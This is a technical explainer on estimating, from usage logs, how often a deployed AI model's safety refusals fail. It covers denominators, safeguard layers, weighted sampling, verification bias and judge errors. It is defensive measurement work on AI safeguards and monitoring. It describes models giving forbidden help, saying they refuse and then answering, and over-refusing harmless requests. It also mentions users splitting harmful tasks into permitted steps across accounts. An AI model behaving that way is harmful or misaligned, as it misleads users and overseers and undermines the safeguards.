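# Estimating how often a deployed AI model's safety refusals fail, from its usage logs

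## What counts as a refusal failure, and out of what

The company that operates an AI system writes a policy on what help the system must not give, such as instructions for making a weapon or a script for defrauding someone. Developers train the model to follow that policy. A safety refusal is a response in which the system declines to give help that the policy forbids. Because the training is imperfect, the system sometimes gives substantive help that the policy forbids, and each such response is a refusal failure.

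The most direct evidence of how often safety refusals fail is the deployment log, the operator's stored record of real conversations and of what its safeguards did. But a count of failures means little without a denominator. Suppose a chat service produces 10,000,000 responses in a month. About 32,000 of them respond to requests that the policy forbids the system to fulfil, and about 4,500 of those give the forbidden help. The failure rate can correctly be reported as 0.045% of all responses or as 14% of responses to forbidden requests, which is about 300 times as high.

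### The layers that can stop a response

The model's own refusal is one safeguard among several. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines misuse safeguards as the technical measures developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of these safeguards for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks every request, rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. Requests that pass go to the model, which may refuse. A second classifier then reads the request and the response together and can still block the answer. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns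 the user, then bans the account. Identity checks make it harder to come back under a new name.

Real services have similar stacks of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's flagship model in September, lists model refusals, automatic monitors, blocks, bans and enforcement after the fact. The stack can also differ between products built on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical model weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. A failure rate therefore describes a deployed system, including its filters and policy, and the rate for one of these products would be a poor guide to the other in biology and cybersecurity, where the stakes are highest.

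A response therefore counts as a refusal failure only if it reaches the user. If the model writes forbidden instructions and the output classifier blocks them, the model has failed but the system has not. An operator may well want to count both model and system failures, since the number of model failures shows how much the filters have to catch, but it has to keep the two counts separate.

### What a log entry holds

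The unit of the log is the turn, which is one response by the assistant together with the conversation that led to it. A usable entry holds the messages, the model version, each filter's decision, an account identifier and the time. The earlier messages matter because a request that looks innocent alone can be plainly harmful in context. The model version and the time let an analyst tie a change in the failure rate to a change in the system, and the account identifier lets them count the people involved as well as the failures.

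Operators need to store the text that the user saw, which is easy to overlook, as well as the text that the model generated. They also need to record which policy applied, because the same answer can be a failure on one account and permissible on another, and the conversation alone would not show the difference. For example, OpenAI sets a more conservative refusal boundary in cybersecurity for accounts that it assesses as higher risk, and it holds the model to stricter limits for users under 18.

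An attempt is a user request for help that the policy says should be refused, whether or not anyone recognised it. In the invented service each of these requests counts once, so a user who rewords a refused request twice has made three attempts, each with its own turn. If a filter stops the request before the model sees it, the block notice counts as the response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar unit for ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, with automatic graders labelling only the last assistant turn of each conversation. Clymer and colleagues use a much larger unit. Their "misuse attempt" is a scenario in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which might leave hundreds of turns in a log.

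Counting by turns misses some harmful use. OpenAI notes in its threat model for cybersecurity that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. If none of those steps meets the definition of an attempt on its own, a rate based on single turns will not include them.

### Sorting the responses

Whether a response is a failure depends on what it delivers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of refusals and found that models often don't do what they announce. A response may declare a refusal and then supply the answer, or promise an answer and not give one. They therefore coded each response by whether it carried out the user's request. Across 200 harmful prompts and 16 models, 17% of the 3,200 responses complied fully, 4% complied in part, and 77% did not comply. In the other 2%, a safety filter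 returned an error instead of an answer. Searching the same responses for apologies and phrases of refusal would have given a different split.

Labelling schemes agree on the clear cases but differ on the borderline ones. Under the instructions in *WildGuard* (2024), a set of open moderation tools, a response either is a refusal or is not. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of how to steer models from flat refusals toward constructive alternatives, uses three classes. Neither scheme matches the definition of a refusal failure, as the table shows for a response to a forbidden request.

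| What the response does | *WildGuard* | *ALTSTEER* | Refusal failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, perhaps offering something else | Refusal | Full refusal | No |
| Declines some parts, helps with others | Refusal | Partial refusal | Yes, if the help is substantive and forbidden |
| Declines in words, then answers | Not a refusal | Partial refusal | Yes, if the answer is of real use |
| Answers, with warnings attached | Not a refusal | Full compliance | Yes, if the answer is of real use |
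| Tries to answer and gets it badly wrong | Not a refusal | Full compliance | No |

A yes-or-no label for refusal is most misleading in the second row. *WildGuard* counts a response as a refusal even if it withholds only one step of a forbidden procedure and explains the other nine, and such a response may be the most harmful one in the log.

The last row has the opposite problem. A useless answer shows that the model was willing to help, but nobody got substantive help from it. To draw this line, Clymer and colleagues grade each response from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model with its safeguards off). An operator that adopts such a scale still has to choose the score at which help becomes substantive, and its failure rate will depend on that choice. It is also useful to count the useless answers separately, because some of them will become refusal failures when the model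 is replaced by a more capable one with the same refusal behavior.

### Harmful requests, harmful responses and refused harmless ones

An operator who used flagged requests as a stand-in for refusal failures would greatly overestimate the failure rate. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels prompts and responses separately, for 6,000 prompts and seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It labels 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.7% of the prompt-response pairs harmful (1,535 of 41,944). Most of the disagreement between the two kinds of label came from malicious prompts that got safe responses.

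The same data yield other rates with other denominators. Since 53% of the prompts were malicious, harmful responses can make up at most about 7% of the responses to malicious prompts. Counted by prompt, 509 prompts, or 8.5% of the total, drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. Whether a request ends in a failure depends heavily on which model receives it, since exactly one model failed on 159 of those prompts and all seven failed on only 18.

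The operator's policy determines whether a request counts as an attempt, and the request's topic is a poor proxy for that policy. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed prompts that an earlier study had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. If those ten requests appeared in a real log, the number of attempts could be anywhere from one to eight, depending on how the borderline ones are classified. A published failure rate needs to give the date of the policy it uses, because when an operator tightens its rules, more requests count as attempts and more answers count as failures, even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

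Refusing a harmless request is a separate error, usually called over-refusal. It needs its own rate, with harmless requests as the denominator, because a system that refused everything would have no refusal failures. One error can become rarer while the other becomes more common. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 0.998 for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of benign requests that were not refused fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers still block some benign uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin. Over-refusals can also far outnumber refusal failures. In the invented service, 9,968,000 turns are not attempts, and wrongly refusing 1% of them would produce nearly 100,000 over-refusals, compared with 4,500 refusal failures.

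### Why test results do not give a real-world rate

Most published figures on refusals come from tests. A developer or researcher assembles harmful prompts, runs them through a model and reports the share that succeeded, often called the attack success rate. That share may differ from the chance that a harmful request gets through in real use.

The trouble is the mix. Suppose harmful requests come in several kinds, and kind $k$ produces a failure with probability $f_k$. If a fraction $q_k$ of the test prompts and a fraction $p_k$ of real attempts are of that kind, then

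$$\text{test rate} = \sum_k q_k f_k, \qquad \text{rate per attempt in use} = \sum_k p_k f_k.$$

The tester picks the $q_k$ but users determine the $p_k$, so even if the model behaves identically in both settings, the two sums agree only by chance or because the test was carefully designed to make them agree.

The results of Li and colleagues show how much the mix of prompts can change the overall rate. Their models declined to comply with 95% of prompts about violent crimes and 47% of prompts asking for specialised advice. A tester who drew 90% of prompts from the first category and 10% from the second would report non-compliance of about 90%. With the proportions reversed, the figure for the same models would be about 52%. Li and colleagues built the core of their set from ten prompts in each of 14 categories, which is sensible for comparing categories but doesn't match the mix of prompts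 in any real traffic.

Testers also choose prompts because they are hard. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark for Astra around production conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It introduced these harder sets after models had come close to the top score on its older ones. The same model can therefore have a nearly perfect result on one set and a much worse one on another, and neither result is its error rate in actual use. OpenAI also ran the benchmark with its system-level safeguards off, so the result describes the model alone.

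Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that is defined only once the tester has specified which harmful goals are included and in what proportions, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. Studies often leave this vague. Some count a prompt as a success if any one of several hundred tries works, and then compare the resulting rate with one from single tries. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

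For several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues tested how well two methods predicted whether a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in production than under the previous model. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on deliberately challenging prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Responses that the new model generated for an unselected sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The unselected sample had less of an advantage where rates changed little. In forecasting the rates for GPT-5.4, it came closer than the challenging prompts in only two of the five categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

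The better method used a representative mix of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) draw the same contrast in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public set of about a million chatbot conversations that researchers collected with users' consent in 2023 and 2024. Others had built benchmarks from small sets of difficult WildChat prompts. Sheahan and Carroll wanted to measure frequencies, so they took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations instead. Hard prompts are still the right tool for finding out whether a model can fail in a particular way, because a random sample may never show that failure.

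### Four rates and the decisions they serve

In the invented service, the 32,000 attempts come from 6,000 users, and the 4,500 failures reach 1,800 of them. Four rates follow.

| Rate | What it divides | Invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Refusal failures by all turns, harmless ones included | 45 per 100,000 turns |
| Failure rate per attempt | Refusal failures by attempts | 14% |
| Failure rate per attempting user | Users with at least one failure by users with at least one attempt | 30% |
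| Severity-weighted rate | Sum of the failures' severity weights by all turns | Depends on the weights |

Prevalence measures how much forbidden help the service gives relative to its size. It suits decisions about the service as a whole, such as how many reviewers to hire or whether total exposure has become unacceptable. It is also the easiest of the four to estimate, because its denominator is just a count of turns.

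To judge the safeguards themselves, an operator needs the failure rate per attempt. This rate helps the operator decide whether a new model version refuses better than the old one, or whether a filter is worth keeping, regardless of how much harmless traffic the service receives. But the rate is wrong if some attempts are missing from the denominator. Suppose the input filter stops 8,000 of the 32,000 attempts and the operator stores those in a separate system that the analyst never opens. The measured rate rises from 14% (4,500 of 32,000) to 19% (4,500 of 24,000), making the safeguards look worse because the filter's successes were left out.

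The rate per attempting user is the share of people trying to get forbidden help who get some. In the invented service it is 30%, about double the rate per attempt, because the average attempting user tries more than five times. This is the figure to use for decisions about account bans, identity checks and limits on retrying. It matters most where one answer is not enough to do harm. In biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that a dangerous actor would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help harder to get. An operator that reasons this way might also count the users for whom refusals failed five or more times. All these figures count accounts, so a banned user who returns under a new name is counted as two people.

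A severity-weighted rate gives each failure a weight according to its harm, so unlike the previous three rates, it distinguishes a crude insult from a recipe for a nerve agent. Suppose that of the 4,500 failures in the invented service, 4,000 are minor, 450 serious and 50 grave, with weights of 1, 10 and 100. The weighted total is 13,500, or 135 per 100,000 turns. The 50 grave failures are about 1% of the count but 37% of the weighted total. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, their share drops to under 9%. The rate is useful for deciding which kind of failure to fix first, but the weights are a judgement about harm that can't be derived from logs, and readers can learn little from the rate unless the operator publishes the weights too.

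### When the rates move apart

Prevalence is the product of two things, the share of turns that are attempts and the failure rate per attempt:

$$\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{turns}} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{turns}} \times \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{attempts}}.$$

In the invented service, prevalence is 0.32% times 14%, or about 45 failures per 100,000 turns. Suppose the operator improves its refusals so that they fail on only 12% of attempts next month, but attempts grow by half to 48,000 while total traffic stays the same. Failures then rise from 4,480 to 5,760, and prevalence rises to about 58 per 100,000 turns. Prevalence rises despite better refusals whenever the share of attempts grows by a larger factor than the failure rate per attempt shrinks. Operators should expect this, because the AI Security Institute predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will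 increase while a system is in use.

Prevalence can also fall without any improvement in the model's refusals. If a new free tier brings the invented service 5,000,000 extra turns, all harmless, prevalence drops from 45 to 30 per 100,000 even though the number of failures is unchanged. Harmless turns don't affect the rate per attempt, but harmful requests that the model easily refuses do. If bored users send 16,000 crude requests and the model refuses them all, attempts rise to 48,000, failures stay at 4,500, and the rate per attempt falls from 14% to 9%, although the same 1,800 people got the same help.

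The counts for the invented service are exact only because they are made up. A real operator can count its turns but is unsure of nearly everything else. It does not know which turns are attempts, because nobody has read ten million conversations and a filter flags only what it can detect. It also does not know which attempts succeeded, because the people and language models that label responses make mistakes. Some traffic never enters the log or never reaches the analyst. For example, Williams and colleagues had to leave out ChatGPT's temporary chats, all business and API traffic, and every conversation with a file attached.

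## Drawing a sample that contains enough attempts

The simplest way to estimate the number of failures and attempts is to draw turns at random, label them and scale up the counts. In the invented service, where refusals fail in 45 of every 100,000 turns, 10,000 labelled turns would contain about 32 attempts and four or five failures. One such sample might contain two failures and the next eight by chance alone, so the operator could not tell whether the failure rate had changed from one month to the next.

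*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) shows how uncertain an estimated rate can be when a sample contains few positive cases. Reviewers checked 4,800 conversations from the code-sharing site that a language model had labelled non-toxic and found 4 toxic ones, or 0.083%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.023% to 0.213%, so the upper bound was about nine times the lower.

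For a rare event with rate $\theta$, a random sample of $n$ turns gives a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{\theta/n}$. To shrink that margin to a fraction $r$ of the rate itself, the operator needs

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{r^2\,\theta}.$$

Measuring the invented service's prevalence to within 20% of its value would take about 213,000 labels. If the operator then made failures ten times rarer, it would need over two million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that in safety tests, too, the number of labels needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

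### Weighting a tilted sample

Nearly all of those labels would go to harmless turns. An operator can find more attempts for the same money by drawing turns with high risk scores more often. A risk score is an automatic estimate of how likely a turn is to be harmful. A service that runs classifiers on its traffic usually has such a score already.

Harm is far more common in the resulting sample than in the full logs. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) cuts a test set of about a million synthetic bank transactions to 3,753 by keeping all 1,251 illicit ones and drawing two legitimate ones for each. If a detector flags every transaction, 33.3% of its flags are correct on the small set and 0.123% on the full one. The paper recovers the full-set figure from the small set by weighting each transaction by the inverse of its chance of selection.

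Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest thinking of a unit's weight as the number of units in the population that it represents. A turn that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 turns. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that turn $i$ enters the sample, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is a refusal failure and 0 if not. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total number of failures is

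$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This is right on average because turn $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to $y_i$. It requires a probability sample, in which every turn has a known chance above zero of being drawn. Weighting cannot correct for turns that had no chance of being drawn. When the same turn can be drawn more than once, Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the closely related Hansen-Hurwitz estimate, $\frac{1}{n}\sum y_i/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance of picking turn $i$ at each of $n$ draws. The two estimates are nearly equal when the sample is a small part of the log.

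A method that is right on average can still give a very wrong estimate from a single sample. *Basu's elephants* (Sheen, 2024) gives a version of a well-known statisticians' joke about this, in which a circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician gives Sambo, an elephant of average size, a 99 in 100 chance of selection and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. The formula divides the chosen elephant's weight by its chance of selection, so if the draw picks the enormous Jumbo, the estimate for the whole herd is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

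An operator can make the same mistake. Suppose the invented service gave each of its 9,900,000 low-score turns a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. It would label about 99 of them a month and almost never find a failure, so its estimate would usually leave out every low-score failure. In the one or two months in a hundred when it did find one, that turn would add 100,000 failures to the estimate, although the true total is 4,500.

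To decide how far to tilt the sample toward likely failures, the operator can use *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949), which shows how to choose the probabilities that minimise variance at a fixed cost. For a rare yes-or-no outcome and equal labelling costs, the best probability is proportional to the square root of the chance that the turn is a failure. Turns that are 100 times as likely to be failures should therefore be sampled at only 10 times the rate. Most of the labels should still go to low-score turns because there are so many of them. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* reaches a similar result for a medical test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99. To estimate that sensitivity, researchers should draw only 6.2% of the patients they verify from those who tested positive.

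### How Pinterest does it every day

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy.

The system first gives every item $j$ seen that day a sampling weight,

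$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ the risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent $\nu$ sets how much views count and $\gamma$ how much the score counts. With both at 1, as in production, an item with twice the views is twice as likely to be drawn, and so, almost exactly, is an item with twice the score. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps every item's chance above zero. New items often have no score yet, and the system fills in a value such as the day's median so that they stay in the running.

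To draw $m$ items without holding the whole day's log in memory, the system gives each item a random key, $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, where $U_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $w_j$ is the item's weight. It keeps the $m$ items with the smallest keys. Heavier items tend to get smaller keys. The system also stores the largest key it kept, because the analysts need it to calculate each item's chance of selection.

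A language model then labels the sampled items. The risk score plays no part in the label. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if item $j$ violates the policy and $p_j$ its share of the total sampling weight. The estimate of prevalence is a ratio:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}.$$

The numerator estimates the views of violating content and the denominator estimates all views, both scaled by a common factor that cancels in the ratio. The system computes a residual for each draw, $e_i = (C_iY_i - \hat{\theta}\,C_i)/p_i$, and uses the spread of these residuals to calculate the standard error. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When a few heavily weighted items might dominate the estimate, the analysts also resample the day's draws many times and measure how much the estimate varies.

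The dashboards show an effective sample size too, which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. With weights $a_i$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2}.$$

To set up the system for a new policy, a team first decides how small a weekly change it needs to detect and calculates the daily precision this requires. It then runs a pilot for a few days with the score switched off ($\gamma = 0$) and on ($\gamma = 1$), and counts the violations found with each setting. Finally, it sets $\gamma$ to the smallest value that gives a sample with enough violations.

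A simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows why the team should stop there. They drew 10,000 items at a time from a simulated population in which 0.5% of items violate the policy. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$ because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

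In production, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the score as in samples drawn by views alone. The company keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method only on simulated data. Violations in that data were about eleven times as common as refusal failures are in the invented service.

Risk scores become less accurate as content changes. In another simulation, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63% but shifted the estimate by less than 0.3%, because the weights depend on each item's chance of being drawn, not on how accurate the score is. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it therefore runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the two estimates agree.

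The effective sample size can fall while the estimate gets better. With $\gamma = 0$ and sampling proportional to views, all the weights are equal and the effective size is the full 10,000. With $\gamma = 1$ it was only 4,300, but the interval was much narrower. The formula depends on the weights and not on where the violations are, and for rare events the number of violations found matters more.

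### From viewed items to chatbot turns

One label on a popular image may cover a million views, but a chatbot turn has only one reader, so each label covers one turn. The sampling weight therefore omits the view count and becomes $s_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon$, which removes a large source of efficiency.

Pinterest can count its views exactly, but a chat operator has to estimate its attempts as well as its failures. The failure rate per attempt is therefore a ratio of two estimates:

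$$\hat{f} = \frac{\sum_i F_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i A_i/\pi_i},$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if turn $i$ is an attempt and $F_i$ is 1 if it is also a failure. The sample has to find attempts that the system refused as well as those it fulfilled. A score based only on the harmfulness of the response would find the failures and miss most of the refusals, so the score should cover the request too.

The most awkward difference is that, in a chat service, the classifier that produces the score may also be the one that blocks harmful requests. When it recognises an attempt, it assigns a high score and often stops the response. An attempt it misses gets a low score, and only the model's own refusal can stop it. With such a classifier, low-score attempts are rare but especially likely to succeed, and the sampling scheme samples low-score turns at the lowest rate.

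### The invented service, worked through

Suppose the invented service sorts its 10,000,000 turns into 100,000 with high scores and 9,900,000 with low scores. It then labels a random sample from each group: 2,000 high-scoring turns and 20,000 low-scoring turns. For now, assume that every label is correct.

| | High-score turns | Low-score turns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the log | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |
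| Turns labelled | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Weight of each labelled turn | 50 | 495 | |
| Attempts found | 600 | 4 | 604 |
| Estimated attempts | 30,000 | 1,980 | 31,980 |
| Failures found | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Estimated failures | 3,000 | 1,485 | 4,485 |
| Failure rate per attempt | 10% | 75% | 14% |

The estimates are very close to the true totals of 32,000 and 4,500. Using only the high-score turns would have given a failure rate of 10%, and pooling all 604 attempts without weights would have given a rate that was only slightly more accurate.

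Three labelled turns account for a third of the estimated failures. If a reviewer had judged one of those three to be a proper refusal, the overall rate would have been 12.5%. If the sample had missed all four low-score attempts, the rate would have been 10%.

Applying the residual method within each group gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 19% for the rate per attempt. The low-score group accounts for about 80% of the variance. This interval understates the uncertainty, since the usual formula works poorly with three cases. An exact calculation for a count of three gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected count, which corresponds to 300 to 4,300 low-score failures.

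This doesn't show up in the overall effective sample size, which is about 20,400 for all 22,000 labelled turns. The effective sample size for the 63 failures alone is only 23. An operator should report both numbers.

A uniform sample of 22,000 turns would have contained about ten failures, and the standard error of the estimated total would have been 32% of its value. The tilted sample reduces that to 21%, which would require about 51,000 labels under uniform sampling. The gain is modest because the score misses a third of the failures.

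Extra labels reduce the standard error most where failures are hardest to find. Labelling all the remaining 98,000 high-score turns would lower it only from 21% to 19%, whereas labelling another 20,000 low-score turns would lower it to about 16%. The operator may still be tempted to label high-score turns, because reviewers find something in them every few minutes, while 20,000 low-score turns yield only three failures.

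The operator can also get a little more out of the labels it has by using the scores of the turns it did not label. It fits a model that predicts each turn's chance $\hat{\rho}_i$ of being a failure, adds up the predictions over the whole log, and corrects the sum with the weighted errors in the sample:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{\text{all turns}} \hat{\rho}_i + \sum_{\text{sample}} \frac{y_i - \hat{\rho}_i}{\pi_i}.$$

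Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, compared the main ways of estimating how common a disease is when only some people get the definitive test, and preferred an estimator of this kind for its robustness. The estimator's advantage depends on good predictions, but in the invented service the score did not predict the failures that cause the trouble.

### When only flagged turns get a review

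Many operators review only what their classifiers flag. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than those who test negative, and researchers then judge the test only on the patients who were examined.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A screening test catches 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors examine all 170 people who tested positive but only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative. They see all 80 caught cases but only 2 of the 20 missed ones, so the test appears to have a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82).

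Researchers have often made this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in the journal *Biometrics* in 1983. It uses the cases found among the examined people in each group to estimate how many there are in the whole group. In the terms of a deployment log, let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged turns, and $d_1$ and $d_0$ the shares of reviewed turns in each group that proved to be failures. Then

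$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{N_1 d_1}{N_1 d_1 + N_0 d_0}.$$

In Alonzo's example, the correction scales the 2 cases among 83 examined negatives up to 20 among 830, which gives the true sensitivity of 80%. In the invented service, 60 of the 63 failures that reviewers saw had a high score, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. The corrected sensitivity is 3,000 of 4,485, or 67%. The correction uses the same arithmetic as inverse weighting. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to three screening tests at once, which would suit a service where several filters can each send a turn to review.

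The correction assumes that, within each group, the conversations examined were chosen at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have. If staff open unflagged conversations because users complained about them, they will find more failures than they would in a random sample, and the correction will overstate how many the filter missed. An operator can make the assumption true by using a random number generator to choose which unflagged conversations to examine.

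A valid correction can't make up for a shortage of cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a screening programme with 500 patients in which doctors examine 40 of the 400 with normal results. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if 2 of the 40 have the disease, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none does. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after seeing no missed cases. A single missed case would have cut it to 70%. The corrected sensitivity of the invented service's risk score is similarly unstable. It would be 75% with two low-score failures instead of three, and 86% with one.

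An audit of a real chatbot shows that checking unflagged conversations is useful, but that a small check has limits. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 randomly sampled conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Here, a failure meant that a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and Ash gave no crisis resources, which is a missing safety response rather than a missing refusal. A language model judge flagged 800 conversations, and the review that followed confirmed three such failures.

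The team then had clinicians who hadn't seen the judge's labels examine 600 of the 20,000 conversations, drawn at random. Six contained real risk, and the judge had flagged all six. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three known failures by each end of that interval to estimate between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

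That last step assumes that Ash fails no more often in the risky conversations the judge missed than in those it caught. In the invented service, where the high score catches 94% of attempts, dividing the 3,000 known failures by 0.94 in the same way would give about 3,200, but the true number is 4,500. To avoid the assumption, an operator has to find failures directly among the unflagged turns, which takes a random sample much larger than 600.

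### Many turns from the same user

In the invented service, 1,800 users account for all 4,500 failures. Turns by the same person tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who gets forbidden help once may ask for more of it in the same way.

This has no effect on the intervals above if the operator draws single turns independently and wants only the total for the month just ended. But an operator may prefer to draw users and label everything they wrote, since reviewers have to read the earlier messages anyway. Each further turn from the same user then adds less information than a turn from someone new. With $b$ labelled turns per user and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two turns by the same user, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

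$$1 + (b - 1)\rho.$$

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. A sample of 22,000 turns would be worth about 7,600 independent ones, and the interval would be 1.7 times as wide as if all the turns were independent. If a few users wrote far more than the rest, the interval would be even wider.

Clustering also matters when the operator compares one month with another, however it drew the sample. If a single user caused 450 of the 4,500 failures and then left, prevalence would drop by 10% with no change in the safeguards. To allow for this, the operator can resample users instead of turns. It draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's labelled turns and their weights together, recomputes the rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting rates gives the interval. Resampling helps little with the low-score group, though,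 because its three failures come from at most three users.

A sample of single turns also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate per attempting user. A user with ten failures is about ten times as likely to appear in it as a user with one, and the operator can't correct for that without reading the rest of the user's turns. Dobi and colleagues face the same problem in estimating the share of Pinterest users who saw at least one violation, and suggest sampling users first and then views within each user. A chat operator could do the same, sampling users with at least one high-score turn at a higher rate than others and weighting each user by the inverse of their probability of selection.

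## Labelling attempts and outcomes, and correcting the errors

Every label in the worked sample of 22,000 turns was assumed to be correct. In practice, a language model or classifier, called the judge, labels most of the logged turns. Both the judge and human reviewers make mistakes. An operator can measure these errors on a smaller set of carefully labelled turns and use the result to correct the rate.

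### Two questions for each turn

Labellers should decide separately whether the request was an attempt and whether the response gave substantive help, because a single question about whether the conversation is harmful mixes up the two. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a moderation classifier. For one model, it flagged 34 responses that their human labeller had not counted as harmful. Of those, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

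Both questions need written criteria for each area of the policy, which research papers often lack. Of the 76 papers on safety testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

An operator that uses a published judge therefore also adopts its criterion for success. Neither of the two criteria below tests whether a response gives substantive help. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a success only if it is complete, clear and on topic, so substantial but partial help might not count. Wan and colleagues' criterion is looser for weapons and hacking, where it counts any response that supplies steps, even if the steps wouldn't work.

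### Getting reference labels

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the correct verdict as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, and the judge as an often poor substitute for that expert. Reference labels should match the expert's ruling as closely as possible, but ordinary human labels can fall well short. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) compares three human annotators' labels with expert-adjudicated labels on 1,000 responses. The annotators caught 79% to 86% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged 7% to 20% of the others.

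The usual safeguard is to have two people label each item without seeing each other's answers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used two raters, who worked independently, labelled the items in different orders, and saw only the request and the response. They made separate judgments about whether the response gave meaningful help, was a refusal, and was coherent. Raters of a deployment log also need the earlier messages, but they should not see the judge's label, the risk score or the model version, because any of these could sway them.

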